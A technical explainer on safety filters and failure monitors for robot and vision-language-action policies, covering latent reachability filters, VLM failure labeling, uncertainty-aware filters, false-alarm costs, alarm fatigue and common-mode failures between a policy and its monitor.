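The first test used a simulated car that has to steer around a round obstacle at constant speed, a problem that ordinary reachability can solve exactly. Using images, the filter avoided a collision from 240 (96%) of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable. A similar filter that had the car's true position avoided a collision from 246. But the world model needed varied training data. When that data contained no right turns, the filter classified a collision as unavoidable from every state that required a right turn.

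In the second test, a simulated arm lifted a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks, but knocking one over was a failure, so a rule that kept the arm away from them would not have worked. In one 28-step sequence, V turned negative at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%.

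The third test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model trained on 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 were random motions, 150 were lifts that spilled candy and 150 were lifts that didn't. The researchers labeled the spills by hand. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single Skittle each. A second, well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hurt its performance.

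The same filter worked with Skittles bags of other colors and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from two of three M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognized the new bags as similar to the old one, while the world model wrongly predicted that they would move the same way. The filter has no formal guarantee because so many of its parts are learned.

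### Where the VLM comes in

Hand labeling is slow, and someone has to repeat it for every new kind of failure. Nakamura and colleagues suggested that a VLM could do it instead. The VLM can judge images directly. It receives an image and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle", and the software sets ℓ to a negative constant if the VLM answers "failure" and to a positive constant otherwise. Alternatively, the VLM can label a set of images once to train a small classifier.

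The second option is much faster. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) uses about 500,000 steps of robot motion to train an image-based filter, and each step needs a value of ℓ. At one second per image, a VLM processing one image at a time would need almost six days. A classifier can also score the latent states that a world model predicts, which have no camera images.

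Reachability analysis can work with a classifier's yes-or-no label in place of the distance used in the classical method. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier for a simulated humanoid that had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. The simulator reported only whether the hand had touched the bowl, so the classifier's output served as ℓ.

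Designs also differ in which component learns from the labels. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three: a classifier or similar component added to a finished world model, a world model that learns to predict the labels during its own training, and a separate encoder that learns from the labels alone. The choice matters because a filter can only distinguish states that the encoder represents differently. If the encoder maps a thin puddle and a dry floor to the same vector, the filter has to accept both or refuse both, however good the labels are.

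### Eleven VLMs as judges of failure

Tabbara and colleagues (2026) tested whether current VLMs could supply the labels. They recorded 5,000 simulated runs in which a π0.5 policy moved groceries and bowls around a table with a milk carton, a wine bottle and a book in the way. They took 250 images that showed a failure and 250 that didn't from these runs, each combining a view of the table with one from the robot's wrist. The prompt named one or two objects to avoid. An image showed a failure if the robot was touching such an object, directly or through something it was holding or pushing, or if the object had already toppled. The last column of the results table covers 10-frame clips.

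| Model | Failures caught | False alarms on harmless images | Failures caught in clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 4.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 22.4% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 8.8% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 64.4% | 5.8% |
| Five others | 0% to 9.2% | 0% to 2.0% | 0% to 7.9% |

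Gemini was the most accurate model, but it missed nearly half of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught more only because it labelled most images as failures. The five models in the last row answered "no failure" almost every time, which still gave them an accuracy of about 50%.

Part of the problem was basic perception. Asked which object the gripper was holding, if any, Gemini was right 74% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 46%. GPT-5.5 was the best at picking the safer of two images, at 65%, but a ranking doesn't show where failure begins, which the value function depends on. GPT-5.5 is older than the GPT-6 Astra model that Shen and colleagues used to supervise robot arms, so newer models may do better than these figures suggest.

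Even Gemini's low false-alarm rate would produce many wrong labels in ordinary recordings, where failures are rare. Among 10,000 images with 100 failures, a labeler with Gemini's rates would correctly flag 56 images and wrongly flag about 475, so nearly 90% of its "failure" labels would be wrong.

### How a bad label spreads

The corridor example shows the effect of each kind of error. Suppose a VLM labels each cell, and the software sets ℓ to −1 if the label is "failure" and +1 otherwise.

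| Labels | V in cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Puddle missed | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Puddle found, cell 2 wrongly flagged | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the VLM misses the puddle, no cell has a negative margin, so the equation has no negative value to propagate backward. This one missed label causes three unsafe cells to be classified as safe. The filter never intervenes, and the recovery policy is useless because all of its actions lead to the same value.

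If the VLM finds the puddle but mistakes a reflection in cell 2 for another one, V in cell 2 falls to −1. The filter then keeps the robot in cell 1, even though it could safely drive to cell 2 and back. A wrong label can also make the filter block other cells. If cell 5 were dry and the VLM flagged it because of a reflection, the values would be the same as in the first row, and the filter would keep the robot out of cells 3 and 4 too.

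A classifier trained on thousands of images can average out some of these errors. If a labeler missed 44% of failures at random, most images of puddles would still have the right label, and the classifier might learn to recognize puddles. But VLM errors are unlikely to be random. If the VLM regularly misses contact that happens behind another object, the classifier will learn to classify such contact as safe.

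### Filters trained on exact distances

Tabbara and colleagues judged the VLMs too unreliable to define failure, so they computed ℓ from distances in the simulator. Their filter still takes the constraint in words. The VLM inside π0.5 encodes the camera images, the robot's state and the constraint as one vector, and a single value function covers all the constraints.

The experiments used a robot arm that had to move a block, or wipe dirt off a table, without touching the objects named in the constraint. The nominal controller ignored the constraint. Each cell below gives, in order, the share of 50 runs with a collision, the share of the task completed, and the share of time steps in which the filter overrode the controller.

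| Filter | Moving a block | Wiping a table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% / 100% / – | 84% / 62% / – |
| One filter for all constraints, exact positions | 46% / 60% / 9% | 48% / 9% / 19% |
| One filter for all constraints, images | 46% / 40% / 18% | 72% / 6% / 13% |
| A separate filter for each object, images | 56% / 54% / 19% | 58% / 6% / 18% |

These filters had perfect failure labels. The one in the second row also had the exact position of every object but still allowed collisions in nearly half of the runs, so better labels alone would not have made it reliable. In recordings, the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it, and it sometimes hit one object while avoiding another. With images, the filter also had trouble distinguishing between the arm touching an object and only passing in front of it.

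The filter did respond to the words. In a separate test of the block task with two objects, the controller steered the arm toward the named object in one run and toward the other object in a second. The arm hit the named object in 26% of scenes and reached the unnamed one in 74%. With objects that had not appeared in the filter's training, it hit the named object in 52% of scenes.

The filter was also slow. It chose among many candidate actions to stay close to the controller's original action, which took about 220 ms. The arm needed a command every 50 ms, so the simulator had to wait. Executing the recovery action directly took only 43 ms, but generally completed less of the task.

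### Showing the robot what to avoid

An image of the unwanted outcome can also define failure. The filter in *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) receives this image while the robot is running, and the encoder turns it into a vector z_c. A state counts as a failure if its own vector is similar enough to z_c, so the value function becomes V(z; z_c). During training, any image in the world model's dataset can serve as the unwanted outcome, so a new constraint doesn't require retraining.

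The encoder's similarity measure worked badly because it reflects everything in the image. Agrawal and colleagues trained a small extra network to judge similarity only by relevant features, such as object positions. In the car test, the filter kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting states, compared with 83.6% without the extra network and 90.8% for a filter built for one fixed obstacle. In a physical test, a person used a robot arm to sweep chocolates on a table, and an image showed where the chocolates must not go. In replays of 30 such sweeps, the chocolates came too close to the forbidden spot less than 2% of the time.

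Specifying a constraint with an image avoids the ambiguity of words and doesn't require a VLM to judge each frame. But the extra network learned from 300 labeled recordings, and the method works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data. For example, a warehouse robot can't use a photograph of a puddle if its world model's training data included no puddles.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

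Even with perfect labels, the filter can be wrong if the world model predicts the wrong future. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car had to avoid a region that never appeared in the training data. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car jumped to a safe spot on the other side. A value function trained on such predictions would rate entering the region as safe.

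Their filter, UNISafe, adds a group of smaller networks that all predict the next latent state. On familiar motions they mostly agree, and on unfamiliar ones they tend to differ. If u is the amount of disagreement that remains after allowing for ordinary randomness, the margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. It turns negative when u exceeds the threshold ε, even if the classifier sees nothing wrong. The equation for V then carries this artificial failure backward like any other, so the recovery policy learns to stay where the predictions are reliable. If even the recovery action leads somewhere unfamiliar, the robot can halt and ask for help.

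In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the filter of Nakamura and colleagues and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe also intervened more often, overriding 38% of the actions compared with 7% for the older filter. On a real Jenga tower, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences that had made the tower collapse. The older filter failed in 82% of them and UNISafe in 8%.

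UNISafe helped most when the training data contained few failures. In a car test with no failures in the data, the older filter did no better than chance at distinguishing safe from unsafe states (balanced accuracy 0.50), while UNISafe scored 0.84. With 500 or more random drives added, many of which entered the unsafe region, both scored 0.97. This kind of protection doesn't cover failures that the VLM misses when labeling. If the recordings include many spills that the VLM labeled as safe, spills are familiar data, so the networks agree about them and the margin stays positive.

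Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction on recordings similar to the training data. As with STAC, the guarantee limits false alarms on familiar motion but does not limit misses.

### Widening caution after prediction errors

Networks that learned from the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, demonstrated this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone and suddenly moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. UNISafe's networks continued to agree, and the car hit an obstacle. Like FFDC, their own filter compares the predicted latent state ẑₜ with the state zₜ computed from the new camera image:

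eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

The filter calculates a radius q from recent prediction errors, then searches all latent states within that distance of the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds. When the car entered the slippery zone, the error jumped, so the radius grew and the filter steered away in time.

In the corridor, suppose the world model predicts that the robot will be in cell 2, and recent errors have been about one cell. The filter then checks cells 1, 2 and 3. Cell 3 has the lowest value, −1, so the filter blocks a move that it would have allowed if predictions had been accurate. If the VLM had missed the puddle, all three values would be +1, and no radius would be large enough to trigger the filter.

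On a real arm, Cao and Bansal replayed recordings in which the robot used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. In 480 runs, they compared the new filter with three others under normal conditions, with a sudden jerk and with delayed camera images. Under normal conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed throws. With the jerk, the new filter and UNISafe still rescued many, while the other two rescued few. With delayed images, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many as the new one. The new filter took 40 ms per step on an RTX 5090, about twice as long as the others.

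In a simulation where the arm had to avoid a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the researchers disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images. But it often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar, and the new filter completed more runs.

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about the radius. Let q̄ₜ be the radius in use at step t, which cannot exceed a maximum set in advance from calibration runs. For a new run of T steps, with probability at least 1 − α_cal,

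share of steps with eₜ > q̄ₜ ≤ α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (Tλ)

The designer chooses α, the target share of steps on which the world model's prediction error may exceed the radius, and λ, which controls how quickly the radius adapts. The terms α_cal and α_traj come from the choice of the maximum radius. The theorem bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not the probability of a failure, because V can be wrong and the recovery action may not work.

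The settings for the real arm were α = 0.2, α_traj = α_cal = 0.25 and λ = 0.05. For a 10-second run at 15 steps a second, the last term is 17/150, or about 0.11. The theorem guarantees, with at least 75% probability, that the error exceeds the radius on no more than 56% of the steps. The vase simulation used stricter settings. Its limit approaches 30% of the steps for very long runs, and the guarantee holds with at least 95% probability.

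The proof also assumes that the new run is statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs. This may not hold once the filter intervenes, because the calibration runs may contain no recovery actions. The bound also limits only the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius, so it can hold even if the error exceeds the radius once, at the moment the tomato leaves the dustpan.

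## What false alarms and late alarms cost

False alarms can make a robot nearly useless if they keep triggering its backup controller, even if that controller always works. The warehouse robot's threshold lets about 5% of harmless frames set off the alarm. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, that is about 1,800 false alarms an hour if each frame counts separately.

The same 5% rate means far fewer false alarms when it is measured over whole successful runs instead of frames, as in *Progress Probes P²* (2026). If the warehouse robot makes 30 two-minute deliveries an hour, a 5% rate means 1.5 false alarms an hour.

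### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A common remedy is to act only after several consecutive frames set off the alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, this would work very well, because the chance of m false alarms in a row would be 0.05ᵐ and each extra frame would add only 0.1 s to the delay.

| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour | Added delay | Extra distance at 1.5 m/s |
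|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0 s | 0 cm |
| 2 | 90 | 0.1 s | 15 cm |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0.2 s | 30 cm |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 s | 45 cm |

Real errors, however, tend to come in bursts. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives two causes of error in locating an oncoming car. Errors from rain can be independent from one frame to the next, but errors from the car's reflective paint keep recurring. A patch of glare on a warehouse floor also tends to cause recurring errors.

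Suppose that after a false alarm, the next frame has a 90% chance of being another one. The 1,800 false alarms then come in about 180 bursts, averaging ten frames each. Requiring three alarms in a row still leaves 146 bursts an hour. Reducing that to 4.5 an hour takes 36 alarms in a row, which adds 3.5 s of delay and 5.25 m of travel before the robot starts to brake.

Long bursts of false alarms also do more harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a nonexistent obstacle that stayed in a car's object list for 24 frames. It required braking at only 1.46 m/s², but the unnecessary loss of speed added up to 17.5 m/s. Two other false obstacles required braking about four times as hard but lasted three frames, and the loss of speed was about half as large.

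A long confirmation period can suit a robot arm whose failures develop slowly. *OGAM* (2026) tracks whether a VLA attends to the right object and stops the robot only after an alarm has lasted 3 s. With four policies, it stopped 87% to 100% of the failing runs and 3% to 5% of the successful ones. The median stop came 5 to 12 s into the run, saving 39% to 72% of the time failing runs would have taken. The warehouse robot would travel 4.5 m during a 3 s confirmation period.

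The Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a confirmation period. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the software held back braking for 1 s whenever it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. The software recognized the emergency 1.2 s before impact, so the delay used up most of the remaining time. The operator, who had been looking down, heard the first warning 0.2 s before impact.

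Braking within the software's limits could no longer have prevented the collision. But if the brakes had immediately reached the maximum of 7 m/s², they would have cut the impact speed from about 17 m/s to about 8 m/s. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to soften an impact. Much of the delay arose earlier, because although the radar had detected the pedestrian 5.6 s before impact, the software kept changing its classification of her and discarded its record of her earlier movements each time.

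### Why most alarms are false when hazards are rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if it has few real hazards to find, just as most of Gemini's "failure" labels would be wrong in ordinary recordings. Let p be the share of trips with a hazard, d the share of those hazards that the monitor catches, and f the share of harmless trips with a false alarm. Then

share of alarms that are real = pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

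Suppose one warehouse trip in 1,000 has a hazard, and the monitor catches 95% of hazards but raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless trips. In 10,000 trips, it catches 9.5 of the 10 hazards on average and raises about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 54 is real. Catching every hazard would raise that to only one in 51. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

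*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument about cars. *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems* (Grove, Atwood and colleagues, 2016) later showed how far alarms can outnumber crashes. It followed 150 trucks for a year. Over more than 3 million miles, their radar and camera systems produced about 885,000 warnings and braking interventions, or roughly ten per hour of driving. The trucks had no rear-end crashes of the kind the systems were meant to prevent.

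Some of the 885,000 may still have helped to prevent a crash. Most of the following-distance alerts went off when a truck really was close behind another vehicle. But 97% to 98% of the alerts for stationary objects were false, often because of an overhead structure or something beside a curve. Automatic braking was more selective. With one manufacturer's system, 60% of the braking events preceded a real conflict and 27% were false. With the other's, 31% preceded a real conflict and 0.4% were false, and most of the rest involved a real vehicle but no need for evasive action.

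### Replaying a failure to see what would have helped

An acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the robot does after an alarm and how much that saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured both in *RESCUE*, published in October 2026. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks, and 262 of 1,562 ordinary attempts failed.

During each attempt, the software saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps. The researchers could then return to a moment before the robot dropped a block, for instance, and try something else. They did this 128,340 times, usually with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, to compare two responses:

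- To continue, the policy simply carries on.
- To recover, a fixed script freezes the arm, lowers and opens the gripper if it was closed, backs the arm away and returns control to the policy.

A third response, stopping and resetting, ends the attempt, restores the scene and starts again. The researchers calculated its cost instead of simulating it.

A saved moment counted as recoverable if a response had at least a 50% chance, by a deliberately cautious estimate, of completing the task in the steps left out of the attempt's 220. The last recoverable moment is the recoverability horizon, and it can differ between responses to the same failure.

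OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered versions of familiar tasks. Only 14 of those failures had a saved moment from which continuing would probably have worked. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use the recovery script. In the 13 failures that had a horizon with both responses, the script moved it later by a median of 40 steps.

The same script did harm when the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its actions. Letting the policy continue could recover 51 of 87 failures, while running the script could recover only 41. A fallback that helps one policy can therefore interrupt another that would have corrected itself.

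Many alarms also came too late. For the 14 failures that continuing could have prevented, the median horizon was step 44. When the robot later dropped the object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so the best time to act was often before anything had visibly gone wrong. When the response was to continue, every real monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon. The early horizons explain much of this lateness, since even alarms raised at random times were late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures.

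### The break-even false-alarm rate

Stopping a doomed attempt saves the time it would have wasted. Stopping a good one costs a reset and a new attempt. The two balance when the false-alarm rate f equals

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d c (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

where Δ = 1 + c (t_fa − T_s). All costs are in units of one reset, so the 1 in Δ is the reset itself. The example values are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm if the robot's hand has hardly moved for too long.

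| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of attempts that fail | 0.137 |
| d | Share of failures with an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | Cost of one time step | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Average length of failed attempts with an alarm | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of the alarm in those attempts | Step 133 |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 61.9 |
| T_s | Average length that the falsely stopped attempts would have had | 116 steps |
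| C_never | Average cost of completing a task without ever intervening | 0.297 |

Each failure caught saves 0.00103 × (220 − 133) = 0.090 resets. Each false alarm costs 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets, almost 14 times as much. Successful attempts are about six times as common as failures, so

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.090 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

The researchers set the monitor's threshold for 5% false alarms, but the rate on new attempts was 7.25%. Acting on its alarms added 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of 28%. Even an ideal detector that recognized every failure at the first step would need a false-alarm rate no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT, and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, to break even.

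Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated real monitors in 15 combinations of monitor and test set, using five measures of detection and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 comparisons, though the comparisons overlap and so aren't independent tests. Yet stopping and resetting after an alarm showed no benefit over never intervening in any of the 15 combinations. A rule that stopped every attempt at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, added only 0.004 resets per task, far fewer than the progress monitor added.

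Using the recovery script instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but there was still no clear benefit for the two unweakened policies. A monitor saved money in some tests of the weakened policy, and it saved the most when 34% of attempts failed. This fits the formula, since f* rises with p. Milder responses also raise f* because they reduce the cost of each false alarm.

### When failures injure or destroy

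In *RESCUE*, every failure was a timeout, so the only thing a monitor could save was time. Dropped blocks broke nothing and hurt nobody. To include accidents, let H be the average harm per failure, G the average harm per false alarm, and s the share of H that an alarm prevents when the monitor catches a failure. Both kinds of harm are in resets. The break-even rate becomes

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d [c (T_f − t_d) + sH] / [Δ + C_never + G + pH / (1 − p)]

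The last term is there because a false alarm leads to a new attempt, which could itself end in an accident. The table uses the other values from the example, with G = 0 on the assumption that false alarms are harmless.

| Average harm per failure, H | f* if alarms prevent half of it | f* if alarms prevent 5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 resets | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 reset | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 resets | 25% | 2.9% |
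| 100 resets | 41% | 4.1% |

The average harm per failure could be 10 resets if one failure in 100 causes an accident as harmful as 1,000 resets. At that average, the acceptable false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 25%, provided the alarms are timely. The monitor with 7.25% false alarms would break even at an average harm of about 1.3 resets. One accident in 7,500 failures would produce that average if an accident did as much harm as 10,000 resets.

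Late alarms remove most of this advantage. As H grows, f* approaches d × s, the share of all harm that the monitor prevents. If alarms come so late that they prevent only 5% of the harm in the failures they catch, the limit is 4.4%, so no accident is severe enough to justify a 7.25% false-alarm rate. In that case, earlier alarms or a faster fallback would help more than a looser threshold.

The result also changes if false alarms are dangerous. With H = 10 and alarms that prevent half of the harm, raising G from 0 to 10 lowers the acceptable rate from 25% to 5.5%. Sudden braking on a road is one example of a dangerous false alarm. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (October 2025), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, described an investigation into about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose systems may brake for objects that aren't there. NHTSA had 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13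 an alleged injury and one a fatality. According to Daimler, most of the false activations were very short and slowed the truck by 5 mph.

Unexpected braking is sometimes less serious. The agency also investigated it in nearly 695,000 Tesla cars and closed that case after software updates sharply reduced reports. OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates* (2026) says no crashes or injuries were reported. G is probably close to zero when a delivery robot stops in an empty aisle, but not when it stops in front of a forklift.

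### Lost working time

The warehouse robot loses 1.5 s when it stops from full speed and accelerates again. If it also waits 4.3 s for a slow reasoner, each false alarm wastes 5.8 s, and the 146 bursts an hour that remain after a three-frame check would waste 14 minutes. False alarms that need a person can waste as much time even if they are far rarer. If releasing the robot takes five minutes, three false alarms an hour waste 15 minutes.

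A factory test suggests how much time justified pauses take. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed soldering robot on a motor production line without a fence. A neural network monitored the space around the robot and slowed or stopped it when people came near. Without interruptions, the robot needed 159 s per motor. It made 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, or one every 172 s, so interruptions and other delays took up about 8% of the time. Workers had to approach every 12 to 15 minutes to load parts and remove finished motors, so most of the pauses were probably necessary.

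The stopping rule can also cause false alarms, even when perception is perfect. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, placed simulated stationary robots among real pedestrians recorded on video. Their rule stopped a robot if a person's sideways distance from it was below a threshold. Because the rule ignored depth, it treated someone 10 m straight ahead as being at distance zero. With exact positions, the rule never missed a person who was too close, but only 5.6% to 31.9% of its stops were justified. It kept the robots stopped with nobody nearby 22% to 52% of the time.

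Measuring the full distance would fix this if the camera could judge depth reliably. In one scene, switching to full distance with camera-based positions cut needless stopping from 20.6% to 1.1% of the time, but the robot failed to stop in 40.6% of dangerous moments, up from 13.0%. Adding a margin for the uncertainty in each position gave a much better compromise, with needless stopping 11.7% of the time and a failure to stop in 15.1% of dangerous moments.

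Averages also hide the delays that can occur when many robots raise alarms at once. In the San Francisco blackout of 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some cars first requested confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that the slow replies added to congestion. If each request takes 30 s, 70 remote assistants can answer at most 8,400 an hour, or fewer than three per car in a fleet of 3,000. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but not when every junction in a district looks unusual.

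### Operators who ignore or disable alarms

People who receive many false alarms stop responding to alarms, an effect known as alarm fatigue. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) warns that high false-alarm rates make operators trust a robot less. It describes two remedies, both of which risk hiding real alarms. One shows the operator only alarms that recur often enough, which may suppress a genuine alarm that occurs once. The other is software that learns which alarms an operator dismisses and stops showing them.

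Workers may also switch off the protection. Germany's statutory accident insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly workplace safety specialists, between 2020 and 2022 (DGUV, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*). Respondents estimated that workers bypassed safeguards on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. The usual reason was that the safeguard slowed or prevented a task, especially finding and clearing faults. About half knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the bypassing, and a quarter knew of a resulting accident in the companies they worked for or supervised.

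The figures are estimates from people who chose to take part rather than inspection results. They also suggest that workers bypass protection less often when it is less obtrusive. Some 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently bypassed movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which people generally find less of a hindrance. A camera-based monitor could have the same advantage, but not if false alarms stopped the robot every few minutes.

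Drivers have behaved similarly. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), from IIHS, which US insurers fund, found that drivers had turned off lane-keeping aids and warnings nearly half the time. IIHS later repeated the survey with nearly 2,400 cars at dealerships around Washington, D.C. *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that the share of cars with their lane system switched on had risen from 51% to 87% in eight years, and that carmakers had largely solved the problem of annoying alerts.

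## When the monitor and the policy fail together

Even a monitor that workers never switch off is of little use if it misses the same hazards as the policy. In a common-mode failure, a single cause makes two supposedly separate safeguards fail at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, give the example of an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. For the warehouse robot, the cause could be a smear on the camera lens that hides the puddle from both the policy and the monitor.

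### The effect of a small correlation

Suppose the policy makes a dangerous error on 1% of trips, and on 10% of trips the monitor would miss such an error if it happened. If the two events are independent, an error goes unchecked on 0.1% of trips. If they have a correlation ρ, the share is

pq + ρ √[p(1 − p) q(1 − q)]

where p = 0.01 and q = 0.1. The square root is about 0.03, so even a small ρ adds a lot to the 0.001 from the first term.

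| Correlation ρ | Trips with an unchecked error | Policy errors that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 40% |
| 0.3 | Nearly 1% | Nearly all |

A correlation of 0.3 is about the highest possible with these numbers, though it sounds modest. The monitor errs on ten times as many trips as the policy does, so even if every policy error falls on one of those trips, most of them contain no policy error.

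A miss rate already includes this effect if engineers measured it on the policy's own errors. If they used staged hazards or another policy's failures, the 10% miss rate could be far too low.

### What the policy and the monitor can share

Two separate programs can still depend on many of the same things.

| Shared part | A failure it could cause in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| Pretrained backbone | The encoder turns a thin puddle and a dry floor into nearly the same vector, so neither model can tell them apart |
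| Training data | The recordings include trips through puddles that did no visible harm, so the policy drives on and the monitor gives the scene a low score |
| Camera | Glare from the loading door washes out the part of the image that contains the puddle |
| Object detector | The detector overlooks the bottle, so both models work from a list without it |
| Processor | The computer overheats, so the policy repeats an old command and the alarm comes late |
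| Network | The connection to a server fails, so neither new actions nor alarms reach the robot |
| Prompt context | A note in both prompts mentions a new glossy floor coating, so both models mistake the puddle for it |

A heartbeat or a watchdog can detect a lost connection or an overloaded processor. But if the fault lies in a shared backbone or shared training data, the monitor and the policy both run on time and produce normal-looking output, so nothing on the robot indicates a problem.

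### Monitors that read the policy's own features

Some monitors deliberately share the policy's network. They take as input the policy's features, the vectors that the network computes between the camera image and the motor command.

*SAFE* (2025) reports that features from one VLA's failing runs gather in the same region of feature space, even when the runs come from different tasks. A small network trained on successful and failed runs learns to recognize such regions and computes a failure score from the policy's last-layer features. As in STAC, conformal prediction sets the threshold.

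VLA-FAIL needs no failed runs. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine two detectors, either of which can raise the alarm. One measures how far the current features are from those in the policy's training data:

score = maxₛ (fₛ − μₛ)ᵀ Σₛ⁻¹ (fₛ − μₛ)

Here fₛ is the feature vector for the s-th planned action, and μₛ and Σₛ are the mean and covariance of such vectors in the training data. Policies such as π0.5 turn random noise into actions, and the noise also affects the features, so the detector uses the same noise sample every time. The other detector compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, as STAC does, but needs only one sample of each plan. It divides the mismatch by the arm's speed because a given error matters more in a slow, precise movement.

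Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use a linear probe, a weighted sum of the features, to estimate what share of the task remains. If successful runs take μ steps on average, the score at step t is

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose successful runs average 100 steps. At step 60, about 40% of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is 0.3, meaning the robot is well behind schedule.

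In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to make the features readable with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They keep the directions that reliably match a named concept. If "gripper about to close" is active but "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor can report that the policy is about to close the gripper too early.

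| Monitor | Trains on failed runs | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Yes | AUC 0.73 to 0.85 on new tasks | Highest AUC of the methods compared |
| Seligmann and colleagues | No | Average precision 0.94 with the policy X-VLA, 0.72 with π0.5 | Average precision 0.86 to 1.00 with X-VLA, 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | No | AUC 0.91 for whole runs, 0.79 for single moments | AUC 0.78 for single moments |
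| Ahmed and colleagues | Yes | AUC 0.58 to 1.00 with three policies | AUC 0.60 to 0.84 |

These monitors are fast because the policy has already done most of the computing. VLA-FAIL adds 1 to 3 ms to each policy call. The progress probe takes 0.026 ms, while Robometer, a VLM with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video, takes 550 ms, in which time the warehouse robot travels 83 cm.

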